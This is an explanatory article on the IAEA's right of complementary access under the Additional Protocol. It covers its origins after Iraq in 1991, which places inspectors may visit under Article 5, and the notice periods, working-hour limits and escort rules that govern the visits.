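# Complementary access: the right of IAEA inspectors to look beyond declared nuclear material

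## What complementary access is and why it was created

Complementary access is the right of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors to visit places that ordinary nuclear inspections do not reach. The IAEA verifies that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, through accounting, inspections and other measures known as "safeguards". The right of complementary access comes from the Additional Protocol, a second treaty that a state may add to its basic safeguards agreement, which does not itself grant the right. The standard text is the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, often cited by its document number, INFCIRC/540. Under a protocol, inspectors can ask to see places such as an office block beside a reactor, a uranium mine or a workshop that assembles centrifuges. The conditions for access depend on the kind of place.

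### How a comprehensive safeguards agreement works

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The state agrees in the first paragraph to accept safeguards on all source and special fissionable material (broadly, uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all its peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA has both the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all of that material.

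In practice the work resembles a financial audit. The state reports its nuclear material and describes the design of each facility. Facilities then keep their books by "material balance area", a zone in which the operator measures whatever enters, leaves or stays. From time to time the operator stops and counts the stock. The gap between the books and the count has a name:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − counted closing stock

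Suppose a fuel plant opens the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. Its books then show 520 kg. If the count comes to 519 kg, someone has to explain the missing kilogram, which could be due to measurement error or diversion. The state must report the balance to the Agency within 30 days of the count.

Inspectors then test the figures. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), they may examine records, measure the material independently, check the calibration of the operator's instruments, obtain duplicate samples and use cameras and seals. Early in an agreement, they do this through "ad hoc" inspections, in which they can go anywhere that the state's initial report, or an inspection following up on it, indicates nuclear material. Once the state and the Agency have agreed on detailed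 annexes for each facility, inspections become routine and access narrows to the accounting records and the "strategic points" that the annexes list. Strategic points are locations in declared facilities which, taken together and under normal conditions, give the Agency the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. A typical candidate is a spot where the operator weighs or samples material.

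This is a reasonable way to detect the diversion of declared material, and it spares operators a good deal of intrusion. But it does little to detect material that the state never declared. Such material is missing from both sides of the equation above, so the balance still closes. A building with no declared material also has no strategic point, so routine inspectors have no right to enter it.

### Iraq in 1991

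Iraq had been under a safeguards agreement since 1972. In January 1992 the UK Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, listed for Parliament the facilities Iraq had declared to the Agency. They included two research reactors at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave Agency teams much wider powers to search the country.

The first inspection team quickly located most of Iraq's declared nuclear material, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). At the height of the bombing, the Iraqis had moved irradiated highly enriched uranium from Tuwaitha to pits in farmland, and they readily showed inspectors where the pits were. An auditor checking only the declared material would have found little wrong.

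Demetrius Perricos, who led the Agency's inspection team in Iraq, said pre-war inspectors had visited only three or four buildings at Tuwaitha: the two reactors, a small store and a laboratory-scale fabrication plant. In the same remarks, quoted by The Washington Institute, a US think tank, he said that after the war his team found a whole research and development area on the site "where safeguards inspectors had never been before". Iraq had done most of its clandestine development work there. Perricos told PNNL, a US national laboratory, that escorts had kept close to the pre-war inspectors on their visits to two or three facilities.

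Iraq had also built equipment for electromagnetic isotope separation, which enriches uranium using large magnets, and by mid-1991 it was keeping that equipment in military camps outside Tuwaitha. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes how Iraqi personnel held inspectors at the front gate of one camp and fired warning shots while a convoy tried to slip out the back. Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 had listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but only the nuclear material the Agency already knew about.

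The two gaps called for different remedies. A right to enter any building on a declared site would have helped at Tuwaitha, but not with a camp that appeared on no list. Even at Tuwaitha, that right would have been much more useful if inspectors had also had a statement of each building's purpose to check against what they found. The reform that followed therefore paired new access with new information.

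### From Programme 93+2 to the Additional Protocol

Iraq was the main shock, but the Agency had also had difficulty verifying North Korea's nuclear inventory. The same kind of exercise had been much easier in South Africa, where the government cooperated. In a series of decisions from 1992, the Board of Governors, the Agency's political body of member states, reaffirmed that safeguards must test whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. The legal duty had always covered all nuclear material, but the Agency lacked the tools to check all of it.

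In December 1993 the IAEA's secretariat proposed "Programme 93+2", named for the two years from 1993 allotted to evaluating the technical, financial and legal aspects of a package of reforms. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996), the secretariat divided the package by legal basis in June 1995. Part 1 contained the measures that, in its view, existing agreements already allowed, while Part 2 contained those that needed "complementary legal authority". Complementary access is access under that authority.

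The same technique often fell into both parts. Environmental sampling, for example, means collecting dust, soil, water, vegetation or similar material to look for traces of nuclear activity. Inspectors could already swab surfaces wherever they had a right to be, so sampling in those places went into Part 1, and sampling anywhere else went into Part 2. The Agency already had the right to make unannounced routine inspections at strategic points, but arriving at a facility and asking on the spot to see an unrelated building on the site needed new authority. The Agency could ask about research that used nuclear material at declared places, but it had no general right to information about centrifuge research that used none.

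Part 1 also included questionnaires about national accounting systems, information on decommissioned facilities, and cameras and electronic seals that transmit their data to Vienna. Part 2 covered most of what the Agency wanted to know about buildings without nuclear material, equipment factories, mines, and trade in nuclear equipment. It was debatable which part some items belonged in. For instance, the secretariat thought existing agreements might already entitle it to some of the information on raw uranium and exempted material, but it put the whole item in Part 2, without conceding that it lacked those rights under the existing agreements.

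The secretariat went ahead with Part 1, and by the end of July 1996 it had sent its questionnaire to 59 states and two regional systems but received only 25 replies. Part 2, however, needed a treaty text that governments would sign. Two discussion drafts circulated in the winter of 1995–96, and a formal proposal followed in May 1996. The Board set up a drafting committee in June, and representatives of 61 states spent three days in July reviewing the text article by article. Governments worried about the burden, about commercial and technical secrets, and about constitutional limits on searches of private property. The Board's chairman asked for a balance between these interests and the Agency's need for access.

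The secretariat responded to concerns about burden by saying it would use the new access sparingly. It said it did not intend to check the new declarations "mechanistically", a word that remained in Article 4 of the final protocol, and it planned only about 200 person-days of the new activities in 1997. It also acknowledged that the package had limits. It expected high assurance that nothing undeclared was happening at sites with safeguarded material, but lower assurance for the state as a whole. In Iraq's case, this means the package strongly addressed the problem of the hidden buildings at Tuwaitha but was less effective for the camps.

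The Board approved the model protocol in May 1997, a date the IAEA gives in its own booklet on strengthened safeguards.

Most of the access rights apply to things the state has listed in the expanded declaration required by Article 2 of the protocol. The state must describe every building on each "site", which is the area it declares around a nuclear facility or around certain "locations outside facilities", such as some laboratories, where people customarily use small amounts of nuclear material. A site also includes closely associated buildings. The state must report fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and the makers of certain specialised products, such as enrichment centrifuges or zirconium-alloy tubes for fuel. It must also report uranium mines and concentration plants, larger holdings of uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel making or enrichment, material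 exempt from safeguards, and some nuclear waste on which safeguards have ended. Finally, it declares its imports and exports of listed equipment and its plans for the fuel cycle. Some small quantities are excluded. For example, the state reports exports of raw uranium for non-nuclear purposes only if a single export exceeds ten tonnes, or if smaller exports to the same country total more than ten tonnes in a year. Analysts in Vienna compare the declaration with what they know from other sources. They check that a reported process is matched by the equipment it needs, and ask for an explanation if they see the equipment but no reported process.

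### Which states have accepted it

The Additional Protocol binds only the states that accept it. A state with a comprehensive agreement can decline the protocol or delay accepting it, but it cannot accept only some of its measures, because the Board asked that protocols with such states contain every measure in the model, as the IAEA notes in the foreword to the text. The Board approves the individual protocol, the state signs it, and it then enters into force, sometimes on signature and sometimes much later. According to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), Australia completed all three steps between September and December 1997. Algeria got its approval in 2004, signed in 2018 and still had no protocol in force at the end of 2024.

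On 30 June 2025, the date of the latest available official count, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. Of these, 144 also had additional protocols in force; 138 of them had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the other six had other kinds. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 states at the end of 2024 with a comprehensive agreement in force but no additional protocol.

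Governments disagree about how voluntary joining the protocol should remain. The European Union told the Agency's Board in 2026 that a comprehensive agreement together with a protocol is the current standard of verification under the NPT, according to the statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament site, reports that Brazil opposes making a voluntary measure the standard. A draft final document from an NPT review conference tried to accommodate both positions by calling joining a "sovereign decision" but the protocol a legal obligation once in force.

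The choice affects what the Agency can conclude. For 2024 the IAEA drew its "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, for 75 of the 137 states that then had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. For states without a protocol, its conclusions cover only the material the state has declared. Fast access does not make up for this limit. The proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would allow inspections on as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Tuwaitha was also a declared site, so it matters a great deal whether inspectors may enter every building on a site or only the declared facilities.

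### How it differs from other visits

Inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Different kinds of visit may look alike to a facility's operator, and inspectors often combine them, but the legal basis of each determines where inspectors may go. Besides routine inspection and complementary access, two kinds of visit under the basic agreement are relevant here. In design information verification, inspectors compare a facility with the state's description of it. The Agency can also seek a special inspection when its information is not good enough, though it has seldom done so.

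| Visit | Trigger | Place | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | The Agency's regular programme, including some unannounced visits | Strategic points in declared facilities, and the accounting records | To check declared nuclear material against reports and records |
| Design information verification | Design information from the state, then periodic rechecks from construction to decommissioning | Declared facilities, including rooms that hold no nuclear material | To confirm that the facility matches its declared design |
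| Special inspection | A state's report of an unusual event such as a possible loss, or the Agency's judgement that its information is inadequate | Locations or information beyond ordinary inspections, in agreement with the state | To verify the state's report, or to obtain what the Agency needs to do its job |
| Complementary access | Selection by the Agency, a question or inconsistency about the declaration, or a need to check that a place is still decommissioned | Any place on a site, other locations in the expanded declaration, and places elsewhere for environmental sampling | To give assurance that nothing undeclared is there, to resolve the question, or to confirm the decommissioning |

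Design information verification is the closest in practice to complementary access, because it also takes inspectors into rooms without nuclear material. However, it covers only facilities, and the laboratory next door may not be part of one. A special inspection could in principle go to that laboratory, and the Agency kept this power when it wrote the protocol. But the Agency must first consult the state about whether its information is adequate, which is awkward when the concern is a puzzling entry on a list of buildings. The secretariat told the Board in 1996 that it wanted complementary access partly so that inspectors could resolve such doubts before anyone had to call for a special inspection.

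## Which places inspectors may visit, and for what reason

Whether inspectors may enter a place depends on two articles of the Additional Protocol. Article 5 lists the places to which a state must give access, and Article 4.a gives the purpose for which the Agency may request access to each kind. Inspectors may visit some places whenever the Agency selects them, but others only if the Agency has a doubt about the state's declaration. The table follows the corrected protocol text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

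| Place | Purpose of access | Does the Agency need a question or inconsistency first? |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a site (Article 5.a.(i)) | To assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities | No, but it must choose selectively |
| Declared mines and concentration plants, and declared holdings of raw source material, exempted material and certain waste (Article 5.a.(ii)) | To assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities | No, but it must choose selectively |
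| Decommissioned facilities and decommissioned locations outside facilities (Article 5.a.(iii)) | To confirm that the place is decommissioned | No, but access goes only as far as the check requires |
| Other declared locations, such as off-site research without nuclear material and listed manufacturing (Article 5.b) | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Yes |
| Any other location the Agency names (Article 5.c) | To resolve a question or inconsistency, starting with environmental samples | Yes |

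A "question" has to be about whether the state's declaration is correct and complete, and an "inconsistency" has to relate to the information in it. For example, it would be an inconsistency if a workshop reported making a few hundred centrifuge rotor tubes a year but the Agency learned that it had bought enough steel for several thousand. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a bulk purchase at a good price, and the Agency can ask for access without accusing anyone of cheating.

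### Why the reasons differ from place to place

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes how governments arrived at this arrangement. The secretariat's early drafts listed places but mostly gave no purpose for visiting them. From December 1995, several states without nuclear weapons pressed for a much narrower right, under which the Agency could seek access only to resolve a question or inconsistency. Japan proposed this to the drafting committee in July 1996, and Brazil, Egypt, Argentina, Belgium and Cuba took similar positions at some stage. Many of their worries about burden and constitutional limits concerned private firms outside the regulated nuclear industry.

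Australia replied that the Agency also needed access to check that a state's declared programme was consistent with the nuclear material it held or could produce. The United States argued that inspectors needed largely unrestricted access at nuclear sites to make sure nobody was using the buildings for covert work. At Tuwaitha, for instance, the pre-war inspectors would have had little basis for asking about the hidden research area.

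The committee's chairman offered a compromise in October 1996. The Agency could seek access to places where the state had indicated that nuclear material was present, to assure the absence of undeclared material and activities. It could seek access elsewhere only if there was a question or inconsistency. Rosenthal and colleagues think governments accepted this partly because places with nuclear material were generally already under nuclear regulation, while the other places were generally in the private sector.

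If that is right, the dividing line depends more on what access governments could grant under domestic law than on danger. A workshop that makes centrifuge rotors arguably matters more to a weapons programme than a uranium mine does. Yet inspectors need a question to resolve before they can visit an off-site workshop, but not before they visit a declared mine.

### Places open without a question

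On a site, inspectors may visit any place, including buildings with no nuclear function. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), a primary aim of this access is to provide assurance that nobody is hiding nuclear work beside a declared facility in order to use its staff, equipment and services. The guidelines contain a model declaration for a nuclear research centre in a fictional country, Ruritania. It lists 22 buildings and four security gates, and inspectors could ask to see any of them, including the cafeteria and visitor centre as well as the pilot enrichment plant and research reactor.

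The second row of the table covers uranium and thorium that are subject to little or no ordinary accounting. A mine, a stock of ore concentrate or a batch of exempted material could supply uranium to a secret enrichment plant or reactor. Under this row, inspectors may visit only locations that the state has identified in its declaration. A state must list each location that holds more than ten tonnes of raw uranium or twenty tonnes of raw thorium. It reports smaller stocks of more than one tonne only as a national total, and only if that total passes the same thresholds. On a literal reading, a store with five tonnes of uranium concentrate might therefore not be an identified location, and the Agency would need some other basis for visiting it.

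### What "selective" access allows

The opening restriction in Article 4.a applies to the whole scheme. The Agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the information in the declaration. The protocol defines neither adverb. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the negotiating record contains no explanation either, and some delegations did not understand the difference between them.

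Under the basic safeguards agreement, the Agency has to reach a technical conclusion for every material balance area, usually once a year. Many states felt that it sometimes did this by rote, without asking whether a particular check was useful, which gives some idea of what governments wanted the ban to prevent. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that complementary access should not resemble this work, in which inspectors gather enough data for a statistically sound conclusion on every balance. An annual programme that took inspectors through all 22 of Ruritania's buildings in order would be hard to reconcile with the ban. A visit to one of the workshops because its electricity supply looked too large would be fine. The text gives little guidance on cases between these two. Under the preamble, the Agency should keep the frequency and intensity of its activities to the minimum consistent with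 stronger and more efficient safeguards, but the preamble does not specify a number of visits.

Selective access also differs from random access. In January 1997 Germany proposed that the Agency verify information at sites "on a selective basis, such as random sampling". The United States objected that random sampling contradicted selection, and the phrase was dropped. Suppose a site has 50 buildings, one of which hides a workshop, and inspectors can visit five buildings a year. If they draw lots, the workshop has a 10 per cent chance of a visit each year, and the state can do nothing to lower it. If analysts choose the buildings using satellite images and trade data, the chance may be much higher. But a state that has worked out what attracts the analysts' attention can hide the workshop accordingly, and the chance may then be lower than 10 per cent.

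The drafting committee never discussed who would choose the places to visit. Rosenthal and colleagues assume that the secretariat does, and it hinted during the talks at how it would choose. It would ask for access if an inspector saw something that he or she did not understand, and it expected to combine most visits to sites with routine inspections to limit costs. Under the basic agreement, the Agency is to concentrate those inspections on material from which someone could readily make a weapon, so buildings near such material are likely to receive more than their share of visits. The protocol does not confine access to those buildings, however.

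A state also cannot block a visit to a building on a site on the grounds that nothing about it is suspicious. The purpose of access is to assure the absence of undeclared activities, and visiting an apparently ordinary building helps do that. A state that thinks the Agency is overusing complementary access can turn to the Board of Governors, which can cut the safeguards budget or give the Director General direct orders.

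### Where a site ends

Inspectors may visit any place on a site without having a question to resolve, so it matters a great deal where the site's boundary lies. The state draws that boundary in its design information for a facility or its information on a location outside facilities.

The state must also include in the site installations at the same place that provide or use essential services, regardless of who owns them. Article 18.b, which defines the term "site", gives examples: hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive objects), waste treatment plants, and buildings for the manufacturing activities listed in Annex I of the protocol. The IAEA's 2004 guidelines add that a training centre or computing service next door should be included if it is essential to the nuclear work, but an electrical substation some distance away need not be.

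Most sites are single, continuous areas, but the guidelines allow a site to consist of two separate areas if a building that provides an essential service stands apart. At a hospital that has a radiotherapy machine with depleted uranium shielding, the site could be just the room that houses the machine. The guidelines suggest that the state ask the Agency to exempt this uranium from safeguards, after which the hospital would no longer count as a location outside facilities. Sites are harder to define at universities, where nuclear and non-nuclear departments may share a campus. The guidelines advise the state to declare the buildings relevant to the nuclear work and to provide information on neighbouring buildings separately.

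Ruritania's declaration includes a boundary problem of this kind. The site once included three more buildings, B-1, B-2 and B-3, where researchers had studied how to mine and refine low-grade uranium ore. The work stopped when it became clear that the uranium would cost more to recover than it would sell for. Ruritania then sold the buildings to private companies working in bio-engineering and solid-state physics, and its new boundary leaves them out. While the buildings were part of the site, inspectors could have asked to enter them for general assurance alone. Now they need a question or inconsistency to resolve. A better argument for the change than the sale is that the buildings no longer have anything to do with the nuclear centre. The sale by itself would not justify it, since ownership does not matter.

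A less honest state could use the same manoeuvre to put a sensitive building out of inspectors' reach. Under the guidelines, which are only advisory, states should explain any boundary that looks "idiosyncratic", such as one that seems to bend around a building, or one that differs from an earlier version. They should also mark the exact boundary on a map, with coordinates if possible, so that analysts can match each building with satellite images.

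Article 2.b.(ii) gives the Agency a firmer way to challenge a site's boundary. If it thinks that a place outside the boundary is functionally related to the site, it can ask what goes on there and who is responsible, and the state must make every reasonable effort to answer. The IAEA's 2016 guidance suggests that states include such places in the site from the start to avoid these requests. But the Agency cannot itself change the boundary. A place the state describes in its answer becomes a declared location under Article 5.b, not part of the site, so inspectors still need a question or inconsistency to go there.

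States do not have to declare what the buildings on a site were used for in the past. But inspectors may take environmental samples in any of these buildings, and the samples may contain traces of work that ended decades ago. The IAEA would then ask for an explanation, so it suggests that states volunteer this history in advance.

### Closed-down and decommissioned places

The protocol distinguishes between closed-down and decommissioned facilities. In a closed-down facility, work has stopped and the operator has removed the nuclear material, but the equipment is still usable. The facility still has a site, and inspectors can go anywhere on it without having a question to resolve. A facility counts as decommissioned only once the structures and equipment essential for its use are gone or disabled, and it no longer stores nuclear material and can no longer handle, process or use it. According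 to the IAEA's guidelines, the facility keeps its site until the state declares it decommissioned and the Agency agrees.

Once a facility has been decommissioned, the Agency keeps a narrower right to visit, to the extent necessary to confirm that status. In practice this means checking that nobody has brought the equipment back or repaired it. The Agency does not need an unresolved question about the state's declarations to do this. If the decommissioned building stands on the site of another facility that is still running, it also counts as a "place on a site", and inspectors can go there for the broader purpose of checking for undeclared nuclear material and activities.

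The protocol seems to leave a gap for small laboratories that have closed. A closed location outside facilities still has a site only if it had hot cells or carried out work related to conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing. A laboratory without hot cells that used a little uranium for some other purpose, and closed with its equipment in place, therefore has no site. The rule on decommissioned places does not cover it either, because nobody has disabled the equipment. Read literally, the protocol makes this laboratory harder to visit than one that the state has fully dismantled. The practical risk is probably small, because the laboratories left out are those of least concern.

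### Places that open only with a question

Article 5.b covers the rest of what the state has declared. Much of it is research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, such as a laser laboratory studying enrichment. The state must declare such research if it funds, authorises or controls it. It must also make every reasonable effort to report private research on enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of waste. Article 5.b also covers factories and workshops doing work listed in Annex I, and locations the state identifies when the Agency asks it to confirm an import of listed equipment. If any of these is on a site, the broader right applies instead.

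Article 5.c has the widest geographic scope, allowing the Agency to name any other location in the state, including one that appears in no declaration, for "location-specific environmental sampling". Inspectors take these samples at the location and in its immediate vicinity. They may look around and use radiation detectors there only if the sample results fail to resolve the question.

Access under these two headings depends on a question or inconsistency. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the negotiating record makes clear that the secretariat decides whether one exists, though it should consult the state as far as is practical. Attempts to define "question" and "inconsistency" failed. The committee refused Brazil's proposal to require a "significant" inconsistency. Nobody was keen for the Agency to spend time on trivial ones, but the word would have let a state contest a request by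 arguing that the discrepancy was too minor.

Some states also tried to remove the word "completeness" from Article 4.a, which would have done much more damage. If a state conceals a plant, its declaration may be accurate in every line and still omit the plant. If the Agency had been able to question only a declaration's correctness, it would have struggled to justify visiting a place that the state had never mentioned.

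The state normally gets a chance to clear up a question or inconsistency before the Agency asks for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. If it cannot provide access under Article 5.b or 5.c, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency in another way. Article 5.a, which covers sites, declared holdings of material and decommissioned places, contains no such alternative.

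### Voluntary offers and wide-area sampling

Two further articles provide for access outside this scheme. Under Article 8, a state may offer the Agency access to additional locations or ask it to carry out verification at a particular one. The Agency must make every reasonable effort to act on such a request without delay. It doesn't need an unresolved question to justify the visit, because the state has consented. A government facing press reports about a mysterious building could use Article 8 to invite inspectors in before the Agency had formed a view. The visit would provide useful evidence about that building but weak evidence about the rest of the country, because the state chose the place and had time to prepare it.

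Article 9 covers wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors would collect samples at a set of locations to draw conclusions about a whole area, whereas sampling under Article 5.c is meant to support conclusions about one specified place. Article 4 applies only to access under Article 5, so wide-area sampling does not require a question or inconsistency to resolve. But the Agency may not ask for access on this basis until the Board of Governors has approved the use of the technique and the procedures for it, and the Agency has consulted the state. If a state cannot provide access to a chosen location, it must make every reasonable effort to meet the Agency's needs at other locations.

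The approval requirement holds back wide-area sampling, which could fill an important gap. Article 5.c is useful only if the Agency already knows which location to name. Wide-area sampling could in principle pick up traces from a plant that nobody had suspected, and so give the Agency a location to name.

### Five places as an example

Consider five places in a state that has a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force.

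Under Article 5.a.(i), inspectors may visit an office block beside a reactor if it is inside the site boundary, even if a property company owns it and the tenants are accountants. They do not need a question to resolve. If the block were across the road, outside the boundary, the rules for access would depend on its function. If it housed computers essential to the reactor's operation, the state ought to have included it in the site. If it housed an insurance company, only Article 5.c would apply.

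Inspectors' access to a closed laboratory depends on whether it is only closed down or has been decommissioned. Suppose chemists at a university once used a laboratory's hot cells for reprocessing experiments. If the hot cells still work, the laboratory is closed down but still has a site, and inspectors may visit any part of that site. If the university has removed the hot cells and the Agency has accepted that the laboratory is decommissioned, inspectors may return only to confirm that it remains so.

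A state must declare the location, operational status and estimated capacity of its uranium mines. Declared mines fall under Article 5.a.(ii), so inspectors may select one for a visit without having a question about it to resolve. Ore does not count as nuclear material under the protocol's definitions, but inspectors still have access because that right follows from the declaration. An undeclared mine would fall under Article 5.c instead.

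The grounds inspectors need to visit a workshop that makes centrifuge rotor tubes depend on its location. A declared workshop on an industrial estate comes under Article 5.b, so inspectors need a question or inconsistency to resolve. In Ruritania's declaration, the enrichment development centre makes centrifuge components inside the nuclear site, so inspectors could visit it without such a reason, even if it had the same machines and output as the workshop on the industrial estate.

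A final example is a warehouse on the edge of a port that appears in no declaration. States do not have to declare ordinary warehouses, so its absence proves nothing. Before naming it under Article 5.c, the Agency would need information connecting it with nuclear work, such as a procurement record showing a delivery of centrifuge parts. That would raise a question about whether the declaration was complete, and inspectors could ask to take samples. If the warehouse stood inside a site boundary, inspectors could ask to enter it without any such question, and the state would need to explain why the site map omitted it.

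### Is this access "anywhere, anytime"?

People sometimes say the protocol grants access "anywhere, anytime", and "anywhere" is closer to the truth than "anytime". Rosenthal and colleagues remark that Articles 5.b and 5.c together cover, in effect, "any other location in the state". The model text has no exception for military bases. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* similarly lists "environmental sample collection at any location" among the powers that inspectors gain. This is accurate about where inspectors may go, but it omits that there must be a question or inconsistency, and that a state that cannot give access may satisfy the Agency by other means.

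The Iraqi military camps of 1991 show how much these conditions matter. Under a protocol, the Agency could have named a camp that appeared on no list, provided it had some information linking the camp to nuclear work. Inspectors would then have had a right to ask for samples from the camp. Samples are good at revealing uranium that has left traces on equipment or in the soil, but they are much less help with magnets that nobody has yet used. The inspectors could have looked for the magnets themselves only after the sample results proved inconclusive, and by then the equipment might have been gone.

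The Agency must give advance written notice, and access takes place during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, so "anytime" does not accurately describe the text.

The right to visit "anywhere" applies only to states that have accepted the full model. The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT choose which measures to accept. When the Board approved the model in May 1997, the United States said it would apply every provision except where doing so involved information or locations of direct national security significance. Russia and China offered to accept some measures, but not complementary access.

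## How much warning a state receives

Under Article 4.b of the Additional Protocol, the Agency must normally give a state at least 24 hours' notice of complementary access. It can ask for a shorter period, of at least two hours, if inspectors want to see a place on a site in conjunction with an inspection or a design information visit there. In "exceptional circumstances" this notice may be less than two hours. The protocol gives no examples of these circumstances and sets no minimum notice for them.

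The normal notice for complementary access is 24 hours, or two hours for places on a site that inspectors are already visiting, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) correctly states. The Agency can give longer notice, such as a week, but however urgent its concern, it cannot give only two hours' notice for a declared mine, a rotor workshop on an industrial estate or a warehouse that appears in no declaration. Summaries often blur this rule. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, for example, says complementary access provides "entry to a location within 24 hours" and in some cases on as little as two hours' notice. A reader could easily conclude that 24 hours is a maximum or that two hours might apply anywhere.

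A state gets the least warning at places where it is used to seeing inspectors, and more at places where the Agency has a specific doubt, probably for practical reasons. Inspectors at a reactor already have the state's escorts with them and can walk to the next building, while both groups have to travel to reach a workshop 400 km from the capital.

How often the Agency can use the two-hour option also depends on how often it inspects the site. The basic safeguards agreement allows no more than one routine inspection a year at a facility with up to five "effective kilograms" of nuclear material, a unit that gives plutonium and highly enriched uranium far more weight than natural uranium. At a small research laboratory, inspectors may therefore be able to make a two-hour request only during one routine inspection a year and any design information visits. They can request access at other times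 with 24 hours' notice.

### Written reasons and a chance to explain

Article 4.c requires the Agency to give written notice specifying its reasons for seeking access and the activities it plans. The reason can be general for a building on a site, but for a workshop elsewhere it has to be a question or inconsistency. The state can learn from either kind of notice. If the planned activities include environmental sampling, for instance, the operator knows that the inspectors are interested in dust as well as machines.

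Article 4.d gives the state a chance to clear up a question before the Agency requests access. If the Agency judges that delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, it can request access first, but it may not draw any conclusion about the question until the state has had its chance to explain. The state still gets 24 hours' notice when the Agency uses this exception.

The opportunity to clarify a declaration can give a state far more warning than the notice does. In its 2016 guidance, the IAEA expects states to be able to answer a request for clarification within 30 days. The rotor workshop, for example, bought too much steel for its declared output. If the Agency first asks about the steel, anyone hiding extra tubes may have a month to move them before the 24 hours' notice starts. The Agency could request access immediately, but that would imply that it expects the state to hide something,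 which might be unwelcome if the steel turned out to be a bulk purchase.

### Working hours and escorts

Article 4.e limits access to "regular working hours" unless the state agrees to other times. The protocol does not define the term, so the state and the Agency could disagree about whether it covers the night shift at a plant that runs all night. The 24-hour notice period includes non-working hours, but the limit on access can give the state more warning. In a country with a Saturday–Sunday weekend, notice given at 15:30 on a Friday would not normally lead to a visit before Monday morning, which is 65 and a half hours later if work starts at 09:00. A two-hour request made at 16:00, on a site that closes at 17:00, also runs into the next day. Inspectors who want to use the short notice period therefore have good reason to make their requests in the morning.

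Article 4.f lets the state send representatives with the inspectors, provided that the inspectors "shall not thereby be delayed or otherwise impeded". The same condition applies to escorts on ordinary inspections, so a state cannot postpone a visit because its escort is late. The IAEA acknowledges in its guidance that states may have difficulty arranging escorts for unannounced inspections, but says it may carry them out anyway. A national authority with only one qualified escort for the whole country would struggle with either kind of visit.

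### How the notice periods compare with those for inspections

Advance notice can undermine complementary access more than it undermines inspections of declared stock. On complementary access, inspectors are often looking for things that should not be there, which the state may be able to remove before they arrive. When inspectors check declared stock, they are confirming that it is still present. A week's warning will not bring back plutonium that someone has already diverted, although an operator might borrow some from another plant for the day. The safeguards agreement's notice periods for inspections are generally longer than the protocol's for complementary access.

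| Visit | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Ad hoc inspection of material before export or on import | 24 hours |
| Ad hoc inspection to check the state's initial report | One week |
| Design information verification | One week |
| Routine inspection where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 24 hours |
| Other announced routine inspections | One week |
| Unannounced routine inspection | None |
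| Special inspection | As prompt as possible after the state and the Agency have consulted |
| Complementary access to a place on a site, together with an inspection or design information visit there | Two hours if the Agency asks, or less in exceptional circumstances |
| All other complementary access | 24 hours |

In slides on the Agency's work, Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) calls inspections under these rules "hardly surprising". That description is fair for announced inspections, because the notices include the inspectors' names, the facilities they will visit and the period of the visit. If the inspectors come from abroad, the Agency must also give the time and place of their arrival.

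The Agency may carry out a portion of its routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling, at facilities with more than five effective kilograms. Where practicable, it still tells the state the general periods in which it expects to make both announced and unannounced inspections, and its model arrangements envisage an update twice a year. National rules may also allow a delay before inspectors enter. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* requires an operator to admit inspectors within two hours of their arrival for an unannounced inspection.

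How much a two-hour request surprises a state also depends on how much warning the state had of the main inspection. A state with a week's notice of an inspection at a reactor doesn't know which other building the inspectors might ask to see, but it can spend the week clearing out any building it doesn't want them to see. If the inspectors arrive unannounced and ask to see another building at the same time, the state has only two hours to prepare.

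A state might gamble that inspectors will not request complementary access. World Nuclear News reports 183 complementary accesses among 3,011 field verifications in 2018, and 140 among 2,843 the year before, so most inspections did not lead to one. A state that instead clears its buildings before every inspection has to interrupt its secret work each time, which could become very disruptive at a site with frequent inspections.

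### Inspectors who can travel at once

These notice periods matter little if the inspectors cannot enter the country. The state must already have accepted them as inspectors, and they must already have visas.

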